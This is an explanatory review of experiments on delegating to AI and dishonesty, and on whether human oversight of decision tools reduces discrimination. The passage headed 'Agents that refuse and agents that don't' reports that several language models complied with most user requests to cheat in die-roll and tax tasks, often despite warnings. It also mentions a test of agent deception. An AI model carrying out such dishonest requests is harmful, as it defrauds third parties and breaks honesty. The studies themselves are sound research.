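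In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a less private version with 597 online participants in the United States. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Because the researchers knew the rolls, they could tell who had cheated.

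Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program to report for them, using a randomly assigned type of instruction. The percentages in the table are approximate.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Reports that matched the rolls | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each of the six numbers | Rules that left every number unchanged | 75% |
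| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | The set in which reports matched rolls | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The setting at the accuracy end | 15% |

A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered the program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and they cheated at very similar rates.

Because the dial was assigned at random, about 95% of the people using it would presumably have been honest if they had reported the rolls themselves. Only 15% chose the honest setting, so roughly 80% or more did something through the program that they would not have done by hand.

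Some of this drop comes from how the researchers counted dishonesty. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Moving the dial one notch counted as cheating, although it added only about four cents. The main results still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

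### What a vague instruction allows

To cheat by rule, a participant had to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, the participant could ask for more money and leave the method to the program. Köbis and colleagues think this matters because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them tell others, and perhaps themselves, that they never asked for a lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

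Similarly, a manager at a lender who tells the software to minimise defaults may get many of the same refusals as the rule "refuse anyone who is about to retire" would produce, without having to write that rule and see whom it harms. But minimising defaults is a respectable aim for a bank, so the instruction alone is not evidence of bad intent. Rahwan makes the same point about audit logs, which may show that a user asked for maximum profit but not whether the user meant it innocently.

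The dial hid the cheating because participants did not know exactly what each setting would do, and because the word "profit" made the dishonest end sound respectable. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested these two effects separately with 788 online participants in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. About half could consult a table that previewed the program's reports at each setting. The researchers also changed the labels for some participants, whose dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

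The table made no clear difference. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (as much cheating as possible), the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it. Participants who had the table tried more settings and predicted the program's reports more accurately, so they had not ignored it.

Labeling the dial "cheating" instead of "profit" lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The most common choice on the "profit" dial was the maximum (31% of participants). On the "cheating" dial it was full honesty (30%), though a fifth of participants still chose the maximum.

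Participants' uncertainty about what the machine would do therefore explains little of the cheating. The wording mattered more, which fits Tenbrunsel and Messick's account of euphemisms. Participants with the "profit" dial also thought a high setting was more permissible and felt more honest. However, participants could tell from the word "cheating" that the researchers disapproved of over-reporting. Someone who finds a "profit" setting in a paid game might reasonably think that using it is part of the game, and so would not be violating their own standards.

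### Do people ask more of machines than of other people?

People can also get another person to cheat for them, so a fall in honesty after delegation may have nothing to do with machines. To test this, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions in their own words for a chatbot and for a human agent. Participants said they had intended some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. The researchers had predicted that people would request more cheating from the machine, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.12).

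People who typed instructions into an empty text box cheated at about the same rate as those who wrote rules, and far less often than those who used the dial. The text box also allows vague instructions, but it does not offer a ready-made phrase like "maximize profit", which may be why fewer people cheated.

A tax study found that people planned to declare slightly less of their income through a chatbot than through a human agent. Its 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings. The researchers took 35% of the declared amount as tax and gave it to the Red Cross, so under-reporting reduced the donation. On average, participants intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. This difference was statistically significant, but independent raters who read the participants' instructions saw no clear difference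 between those for machines and those for people.

On earnings of $100, an honest declaration would send $35 to the Red Cross. The average instruction to a person would send $29.75, and the average instruction to a machine $29.02, so most of the shortfall occurs whether the agent is a person or a machine. Köbis and colleagues rightly point out that a difference of two percentage points in the earnings declared would add up to a large sum across a whole tax system. But employers should probably worry more about how staff instruct a tool, which changed honesty by tens of percentage points in the die-roll experiments.

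### Agents that refuse and agents that don't

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compared how often people and AI models followed instructions to cheat. The people, who were paid a bonus for matching what the instructor wanted, complied with 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax study. GPT-4 complied with 93% and 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied in most cases. The researchers then tried six ways of warning the models against dishonesty. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of them, but the three newer models usually kept complying unless the user's instruction ended with an explicit ban on misreporting, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

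The figures for machines come from models that developers released in 2023 and 2024 and have since replaced, so current models may not comply at the same rates. *DecepEval* (2026) is a newer test of deception by language-model agents that includes fictional professional scenarios. An agent's own deception is related to its compliance with dishonest requests, but a model could be truthful when left alone and still obey a user who asks it to cheat, or the reverse.

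The results for human agents should go out of date more slowly than those for machines. Most of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, even though complying would have paid them more. When a junior employee refuses, the manager must either reconsider or openly ask for something wrong. In Robodebt, the software that averaged people's incomes had no way to refuse, so only people such as Colleen Taylor could object to the debts it created.

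People can also get dishonest results by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants looked at several agents' past die-roll reports and picked an agent to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A bank that chooses a lending model by its past profits may similarly end up with an unfair one, although the bank may not know why the model was profitable.

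### Sharing a decision with a computer

A loan officer usually shares a decision with a tool instead of handing it over. The officer may then feel less responsible for the result and so behave worse.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger who had no say, a setup economists call a dictator game. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. This made the experiment much longer, but about 35% did it anyway, and they gave away significantly less. A control group had an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of treating the AI as responsible.

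Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman found that generally generous people were more likely to involve it, as were people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility. This makes it less likely that the participants who involved it had always meant to give less. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people use AI to ease their conscience about a selfish choice. If so, many of these participants were probably at least half aware of what they were doing, since they accepted a long delay to involve ChatGPT.

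Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no such effect on behaviour. Their 399 participants, mostly students in Jena, could choose €10 for everyone, or €12 for the people on the deciding side and €2 for the recipient. Some participants decided alone. Others shared the decision with another person or with a computer, and the unfair split took effect only if both chose it. The computer was as likely to choose it as a randomly selected person from an earlier session.

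People chose selfishly most often with a human partner, less often with a computer, and least often when deciding alone. None of these differences was significant, nor were the differences in guilt. With only about 60 deciders per group, two groups would have had to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to reach significance, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

People did feel less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision, whether with a person or a computer. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with a human partner rated their responsibility 14 points lower than those who decided alone, and those with a computer gave ratings about as low. This pattern may explain why *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), an earlier conference version, reported a strong effect on responsibility while the 2018 abstract reports none.

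Organisations that add a human reviewer so that someone will feel responsible for a decision may not get that result. The reviewer may feel less responsible simply because another party is involved, even if that party is a computer programmed to make selfish choices as often as another person did.

People whose decisions train a tool may have a similar problem. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, found that participants made more selfish choices when each person's decisions had less influence on an algorithm's training. A loan officer whose files make up a tiny part of the next model's training data might likewise feel that one careless decision hardly matters.

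### Dishonest advice from machines and people

Sometimes the tool suggests the dishonesty. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that analyses recorded sales calls and advises staff on how to sell more. If deceiving customers increases sales, the software could recommend it even though nobody asked for dishonest advice.

In one experiment, 1,817 online participants rolled a die once in private for up to £3. Most first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, while a comparison group read nothing. Some of the texts came from people and others from GPT-J, an early language model. About half of the readers knew whether a person or the model had written theirs.

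Advice to be dishonest made people less honest, but advice to be honest did not make them more so. It made no difference whether a person or a machine had written the advice, or whether readers knew which. The researchers had screened out incoherent and unclear texts, so a weak model's usual output might have persuaded fewer people.

The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. There may be other good reasons for this rule, but Leib and colleagues' results give no reason to think it will stop people from following dishonest advice. It is less clear why honest advice did not make people more honest when the word "cheating" on Engelmann and colleagues' dial did. Perhaps the advice only repeated what people already knew, while the label described the choice they were about to make.

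### How much of this was unintended

Much of the cheating was deliberate. A participant who writes "please cheat for the maximum", or a rule that turns every 1 into a 6, knows what they are asking for. One of Engelmann and colleagues' participants wanted "to maximise the bonus without straying too far from accuracy", so that person was thinking about honesty and gave up some of it for money.

The people given the "profit" dial are the most likely to have been dishonest without intending to be. Most would probably have reported honestly by hand, yet few chose the honest setting. The preview table should have corrected any misunderstanding of what the program would do. They may still have failed to see over-reporting as cheating, as ethical fading predicts, or they may have known it was cheating and liked having a more polite word for it. The results fit both explanations.

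Participants who chose higher settings also underestimated the program's over-reporting by more. This isn't necessarily a sign of self-deception. The highest setting produced ten sixes, so any wrong guess about it had to be too low.

It is also hard to generalise from these volunteers to professionals. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll task, cheating on every roll earned at most an extra 25 cents, and the researchers paid it. The participants had no client or professional code, and they did not have to sign the result. Professionals have more to lose from cheating, which might make them more honest, but some also have targets to meet and bonuses worth far more than 25 cents. The tax study is a little closer to their situation, because someone outside the experiment lost money.

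### What a test with professionals would need

A bank could run a better test with its own loan officers. They would work on old applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and earn a bonus for each approval. Each unjustified approval would reduce a donation to a debt-advice charity, so that cheating harmed someone. The researchers would randomly assign officers to handle the files themselves, instruct a colleague or instruct a tool. They would need the group that instructed a colleague to tell whether a fall in honesty came from the machine or from delegation itself. Some of the officers who gave instructions would write explicit rules and others would set a goal.

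If 95% of officers were honest when working alone, the researchers would need about 140 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. Detecting a difference of two percentage points, as in the tax study, would take far more officers than most banks employ.

Several weeks beforehand, the officers would complete a questionnaire that asked, among other things, which ways of handling such files they considered wrong. The researchers would need these answers to tell whether an officer had broken their own standards. After giving their instructions, officers could look at some of the resulting approvals and revise the instructions. Those who had not noticed a problem should mostly correct it once they saw it, while those who had cheated knowingly would have little reason to. Some officers might choose not to look, and those officers are the most likely to have been partly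 aware of their lapses.

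## Does human review remove discrimination or add to it?

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act relies partly on human reviewers to counter biased tools. But a loan officer who would never tell a tool to cheat may still turn down more women than men. Whether review makes decisions fairer depends on what they are compared with, because reviewed decisions can be fairer than a biased tool's own but less fair than those the reviewers would have made without the tool.

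### Choosing between two applicants

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received a loan of 100 tokens (about €4.30), which grew to 300 tokens, and decided how much to repay.

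The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" tool used age, education, income, sex, nationality and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" tool left out sex and nationality.

In the main experiment, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third the generic one. Everyone could see all six traits. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well, and the applicants' pay depended on the choices, so discrimination could cost someone a few euros.

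Both versions of the generic tool, one for hiring and one for lending, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told professionals that relying on this tool might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair tool would not. Even so, professionals followed both tools to the same limited extent. When two applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

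Most professionals would have earned more by following the tool. Bankers with the generic tool got back an average of 110 tokens per loan, but would have got 120 if they had always taken its advice. Without a tool, the professionals did no better than chance. Their experience was probably little help in guessing who adds quickly or repays a stranger, so they may have relied on stereotypes more than they would in ordinary hiring.

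### What happened to each group

| Applicants | No tool | Fair tool | Generic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Professionals favoured women | No clear difference | Professionals favoured men |
| Germans and Italians | Professionals favoured Germans | Bias against Italians remained | Italians lost out further |

The original preference for women came from the recruiters, since the bankers showed no clear preference by sex. Without a tool, German professionals discriminated by nationality, but Italian ones did not.

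The size of the generic tool's effect on women is uncertain. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the same experiment, reports the reversal among male professionals, but its main analysis describes only a smaller disadvantage for men in the sample as a whole. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the tool's bias against Italians influenced German or Italian professionals more.

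A strongly biased tool can cancel out or slightly reverse a mild preference in its users, even if they mostly ignore it. Suppose, with invented figures, that recruiters working alone choose the woman in 54 of every 100 pairs of a man and a woman. They would follow strong advice about 55% of the time if they obeyed the tool one time in ten and otherwise ignored it. If the tool picks the woman in only 10 of the 100 pairs, the recruiters will end up choosing her in about 49.6.

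By the same arithmetic, a tool that picks women and men equally often would only reduce the 54 to 53.6, so it is hard to explain why the fair tool removed the gap by sex. Perhaps people reconsidered after seeing that the tool rated sex as irrelevant, or perhaps the gap shrank partly by chance. The professionals had said that nationality mattered more to them than sex, so they may have been less willing to give up their preference on nationality. They could also still see nationality on the screen after it was removed from the model.

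The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a public summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim, but the second depends on what the tool would have chosen without a reviewer. Women almost certainly did better with reviewers than they would have if the generic tool had chosen alone, because the reviewers ignored most of its advice. Italians might well have done better with the fair tool alone than with the fair tool and a German reviewer, because the tool gave no weight to nationality.

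### Did reviewers follow the tool only when it suited them?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair tool to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic tool more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But their statistical analysis does not show that either tool increased the effect of prejudice on the professionals' choices. Before choosing, the professionals had stated which types of applicant they preferred. Those who preferred Italians did choose more Italians, and this link was about equally strong with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool.

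The two findings are compatible. For example, a recruiter who picks the German in 60% of mixed pairs without ever looking at the tool would agree with 60% of its recommendations to hire a German and override 60% of its recommendations to hire an Italian. In an override log, the recruiter would appear to follow the tool selectively to favor Germans, even though the recruiter's bias has nothing to do with the tool.

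The experiment also found no sign that an accurate, unbiased tool helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. In theory, such a tool might do so by showing them how much performance they would give up by choosing the applicant they liked.

Selective adherence means following a tool when it agrees with what one already believes or prefers and ignoring it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) tested for it in an experiment with 904 participants in the Netherlands. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

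When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. There had recently been a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suspect that this had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last, or may not hold in countries without such a scandal.

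Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. An officer with good reasons for a decision can sensibly become more confident when another source agrees. But the officer discriminates if their judgment rests on a stereotype, or if they demand stronger evidence before believing a recommendation that favours a minority.

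### Putting the employer first

After the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers among the professionals. The volunteers could distinguish their own biases from those of their employer and of society. But when their view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it.

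A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. If it is common, ethical fading is a poor explanation for much of the discrimination that reviewers let through, because a recruiter who recognises that a policy is unfair and applies it anyway has seen the ethical question and put the employer's interests first.

Some of the discrimination in the experiment was also quite open. Only 17% of the professionals had said that an applicant's sex was irrelevant. The others may have seen sex as a harmless clue in a guessing game, although choosing staff on that basis would usually be illegal.

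Other results suggest that people were less aware of what they were doing. Professionals rated the two tools as equally fair, even though they had read that one of them might lead them to discriminate. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to follow it. Professionals also favoured applicants from their own country by more than their stated preferences could explain, which Gaudeul and colleagues interpret as unconscious bias. But professionals could describe their preferences using only four levels of importance, so part of the unexplained bias may have been conscious.

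### Risk scores and race

People can also produce a racial gap by counting the same facts twice. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 American online volunteers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each volunteer read 25 profiles of real defendants, which included the defendant's race. Some volunteers also saw a risk score from a model that used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race or sex.

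Because people with and without the score assessed the same 500 defendants, the researchers could measure how far it moved the average estimate. A score lower than people's unaided estimate moved them about 60% of the way towards it for both black and white defendants. A higher score moved them 68% of the way for black defendants and 54% for white ones. That is a relative difference of 26%, but in percentage points, estimated risk rose by 7.5 for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. A gap of about one point could matter to someone on the borderline, though on this measure it was not statistically significant.

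The volunteers also estimated a higher risk than the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and a lower risk for 29% of black defendants and 37% of white defendants. Once the researchers accounted for criminal records and other characteristics, the defendant's race was no longer significantly linked to these departures from the score. The volunteers were adding risk for factors the model had already counted, such as previous convictions and violent charges. Black defendants had more convictions on average, so the double counting raised their risk estimates more.

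This lapse was plausibly unintentional, because a volunteer could make it while trying to ignore race. The radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. Here, the mistake happened to affect one group more.

The scores still made people more accurate. Among defendants who stayed out of trouble and came to court, volunteers wrongly predicted a violation for 17.7% without the score and 14.8% with it. The model alone would have wrongly predicted one for 10.1%. The improvement was proportionally similar for black and white defendants, but the error rate with the score was 18.3% for black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Volunteers could not tell how fair the score was, and those who felt most confident did worse.

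A judge has to consider more than risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that more accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions if people start to care more about risk and less about other values. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk about their work on pretrial release and lending, reports that participants became more averse to risk. More cautious judges would jail more people, and the increase would probably be larger for a group with higher average risk scores, even if judges treated everyone with the same score alike.

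The volunteers were not judges, who have legal training and can hear from a defence lawyer. Green and Chen summarise a study of Kentucky courts, where judges had to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial decision from 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without a bail payment for 90% of defendants. Judges increased such releases only slightly, to 35%, before the rate fell back towards its earlier level. The tool had no effect on racial disparities. Judges who ignore a lenient tool may keep the existing disparities without adding new ones.

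### Recruiters who could not see an applicant's sex

Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, provides more recent evidence from everyday work. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has started by showing them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can consider or skip. The search results hide names, photographs, dates of birth and sex.

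Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Among people with CVs online, they compared a woman's chance of being contacted with a man's. A ratio of 0.8 means that a woman's chance was 80% of a man's.

| How Jobindex found candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if it had contacted its top candidates | 0.70 |
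| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining recruiters and software was fairest. That may be true, but recruiters chose when to look at the software's recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The software's top candidates were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked, with a ratio of about 0.71 compared with 0.68 for the others, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. Much of the combination's apparent advantage could therefore come from differences between the vacancies. The size of that advantage is also unclear, because the text gives 0.063 while the table of results implies 0.041.

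The evidence that recruiters improved on the software's choices is stronger, because it comes from the same vacancies. The ratio was 0.71 for the software's top candidates, 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from its list, and 0.88 for the extra candidates recruiters then found themselves.

Recruiters couldn't see who was a woman, although a CV can contain clues, so they probably did not reduce the software's bias by deliberately favouring women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its bias from the period when recruiters could see names and photographs. If so, today's recruiters were partly correcting the prejudice of earlier ones. Women's chances were also better among the candidates recruiters contacted than among those they only viewed, which may mean that a closer look at the CVs helped.

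Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so replacing a few prejudiced people would not have solved the problem. The pattern also varied by occupation. Even relative to the CVs available in the same field, a female electrician's chance of being contacted was 59% of a male electrician's. In childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women, a woman's chance was 73% of a man's. In executive management, women had a better chance than men.

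Kaya works for Jobindex, and the study measured who was contacted, not who got a job. Kaya and Bogers found that better-balanced lists drew no fewer positive replies from candidates, so the company had little reason to fear that fairness would mean fewer good matches.

### When an override makes a decision fairer

An override tends to make outcomes fairer when the reviewer is less biased than the tool, as the Danish recruiters seem to have been, or has relevant information that the tool lacks, as an officer who reads a severance agreement does. Overrides tend to make outcomes less fair when a reviewer can see a trait that the tool does not use and has a preference about it, as the German professionals did. This can also happen when a reviewer gives extra weight to something the tool has already counted.

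A reviewer can remove discrimination and add to it in the same job. Someone reviewing the generic tool might correct its bias against women and add to its bias against Italians. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment in which people chose from lists that software had balanced by sex. Balancing the lists reduced bias in some professions, but not in others where people had strong preferences. A total override rate is therefore a poor measure of fairness, and so is an audit that tests the tool alone.

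The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, including fairness. To check this, an organisation would need to record what the tool recommended for each group, what reviewers decided, and what then happened to the people. The Jobindex data cover the first two for women and men, but not who was hired. The Kentucky study covers actual releases, but a change in the overall racial gap can't show whether particular overrides widened or narrowed it.

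A stronger test would randomly assign cases either to reviewers who could see the tool's recommendation or to reviewers who could not, then compare the results for each demographic group. It would need reliable data on who belongs to which group, which many organisations avoid collecting. Jobindex stopped asking new applicants for their sex in September 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer it from first names to find out whether women were getting a fair chance.

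## Which safeguards make review work?

Jobindex tried to make its recruiters fairer by hiding applicants' sex from them. Other safeguards include telling reviewers about the tool's mistakes, making them decide before they see its recommendation, and changing how many files they get and who checks their decisions afterwards. A bank could adopt several at once, but all of them take time or money, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

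### Warning reviewers that the tool makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants played clinicians who had to decide whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. They judged 60 pictures with an AI's recommendation on the screen, then 25 more without it. The AI was correct on 50 of the 60 pictures. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60–40 mix of colours, so participants could have noticed the pattern in its mistakes.

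The table shows how often participants misjudged that type of picture. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Participants | What they read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 198 online volunteers | General warning | 17% | 14% |
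| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 243 online volunteers | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute advise developers to state a tool's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment only weakly supports this advice, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the pictures with AI.

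The general warning, which said that AI can be biased and make mistakes, cut errors by nearly half in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and warned participants made about eight times as many errors as those working without AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped later, because once the AI was off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the benefit is uncertain.

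In the third experiment, participants with AI followed it in about a third of the cases where it was wrong, even though most knew it made mistakes. More than 80% of both groups with AI said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. Ignorance of the AI's mistakes was therefore not the main problem. A specific notice, such as "this score ignores severance pay", might help a loan officer more because it identifies the files that need attention. The experiments did not test such notices, or whether professionals keep reading a warning they see every day.

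### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions with an AI. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some got no help. Others immediately saw an AI's suggestion and an explanation, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence level when it was unsure.

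In the three forcing designs, participants made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to get it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The main result combines the three designs, so it does not show how much deciding first contributes.

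The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked. *To Trust or to Think* also reports that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more on average, so a bank that used these designs might mostly improve the work of officers who were already inclined to think hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

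Deciding first also gives the bank a record of each officer's own view. The bank can then count how often the tool's advice led officers to abandon a right answer and how often it led them to correct a wrong one. It cannot get these counts from an ordinary override log. But deciding first does not prevent deference. The West Point cadets identified each aircraft before they got any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

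Requiring loan officers to decide before they see the tool's score could make prejudice harder to correct. An officer who has already written "decline" because of an applicant's accent may defend that answer when a fairer score appears. Deciding first therefore mainly guards against deference to the tool, and a bank worried about biased overrides needs another safeguard as well.

### Explanations of the recommendation

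Developers often add explanations to help reviewers notice when a tool's reasoning is faulty. Noticing this requires studying each explanation, which is hard work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

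*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations lead people to abandon correct answers. Two hundred online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their judgments after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered the AI's data so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants gave up 1.0 correct answer and corrected 0.6 wrong ones, so their judgments were slightly less accurate after they saw the AI's answers.

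Explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer, and this clarity had opposing effects. People who found the reasoning clearer were directly less likely to abandon a correct answer. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these made them more likely to give way. In the statistical model, the effects add up as follows:

−0.255 (direct effect) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

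The positive total means that participants who found the AI's reasoning clearer abandoned more answers overall. But the researchers could not assign that impression at random, and participants who had given way several times might have rated the AI as competent afterwards to justify it. Actually receiving explanations was only weakly correlated with abandoning correct answers, and the correlation of 0.105 could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues therefore show a plausible way for explanations to backfire, but give little evidence of how much harm they do in total.

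An explanation should help most when the reviewer can check it against other information. If the screen shows "no current income" as the reason for a red light, an officer who has read the severance agreement can see what the tool missed. An officer who hasn't read it can tell only that the reason sounds sensible.

### Software that asks questions

A reflection machine prompts users to question their reasoning and offers no recommendation of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one that could work alongside a medical tool. It could flag conflicting data or an unusual patient, or prompt the doctor to consider a less likely diagnosis. They also propose "defeaters", signals that a particular recommendation may be unreliable and that the user must look at other evidence before going on. A defeater for a loan officer might appear whenever an applicant has an irregular income, because the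 tool's training data included few such people.

Reviewers might defer to the reflection machine instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it gives people less to defer to because it asks questions and does not supply facts. That is partly convincing, but questions also direct attention. A machine that always asks about missed payments and never about future income could narrow a review as much as a badly designed form.

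Reflection machines need spare time, which rules out decisions that people must make in seconds. The case for them is an argument supported by early work in medicine and public safety, and it does not include measurements of how many errors they prevent.

Of the remedies discussed here, reflection machines address ethical fading most directly. They ask reviewers questions such as "what would a refusal mean for this applicant?", which remind them that a decision affects a person even when a score makes it look purely financial. There is reason for caution, though, because the finding that signing at the top of a form makes people more honest failed to replicate. Reviewers may also soon answer a question that appears on every file without thinking.

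### What employers can change

**Planted test cases.** A bank can mix in files on which it knows the tool's recommendation is wrong, and count how many its officers catch. Similarly, airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) proposes similar studies, in which reviewers supervise a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct its errors, but it does not report one.

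Planted cases would let the bank measure the share of the tool's mistakes that reviewers correct. In the earlier invented lending example, reviewers who corrected less than 19% did more harm than good. An officer who catches 6 of 20 planted errors has a rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, which is too wide to judge one person. If a whole team catches 30 out of 100, the interval is 21% to 40%, which is just narrow enough to rule out 19%. The bank also has to plant files with correct recommendations, or officers could score well by overriding everything. It would have to make the fictitious applicants believable, and officers would spend time reviewing them.

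**Written reasons.** Many organisations ask reviewers to explain an override but not an acceptance. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that this makes disagreement more work than agreement and turns the tool's answer into the default. *Unveiling the hidden layer* proposes requiring reviewers to justify accepting an AI's explanation and changing their first judgment, but does not test this remedy.

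A 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues gives some indirect support. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer only for a separate tracking task. So a bank that asks officers to justify their decisions but judges them on speed should expect little benefit from the justifications. Asking for a fact from the file may also work better than asking for a reason, since anyone can write "consistent with risk profile" without opening the file.

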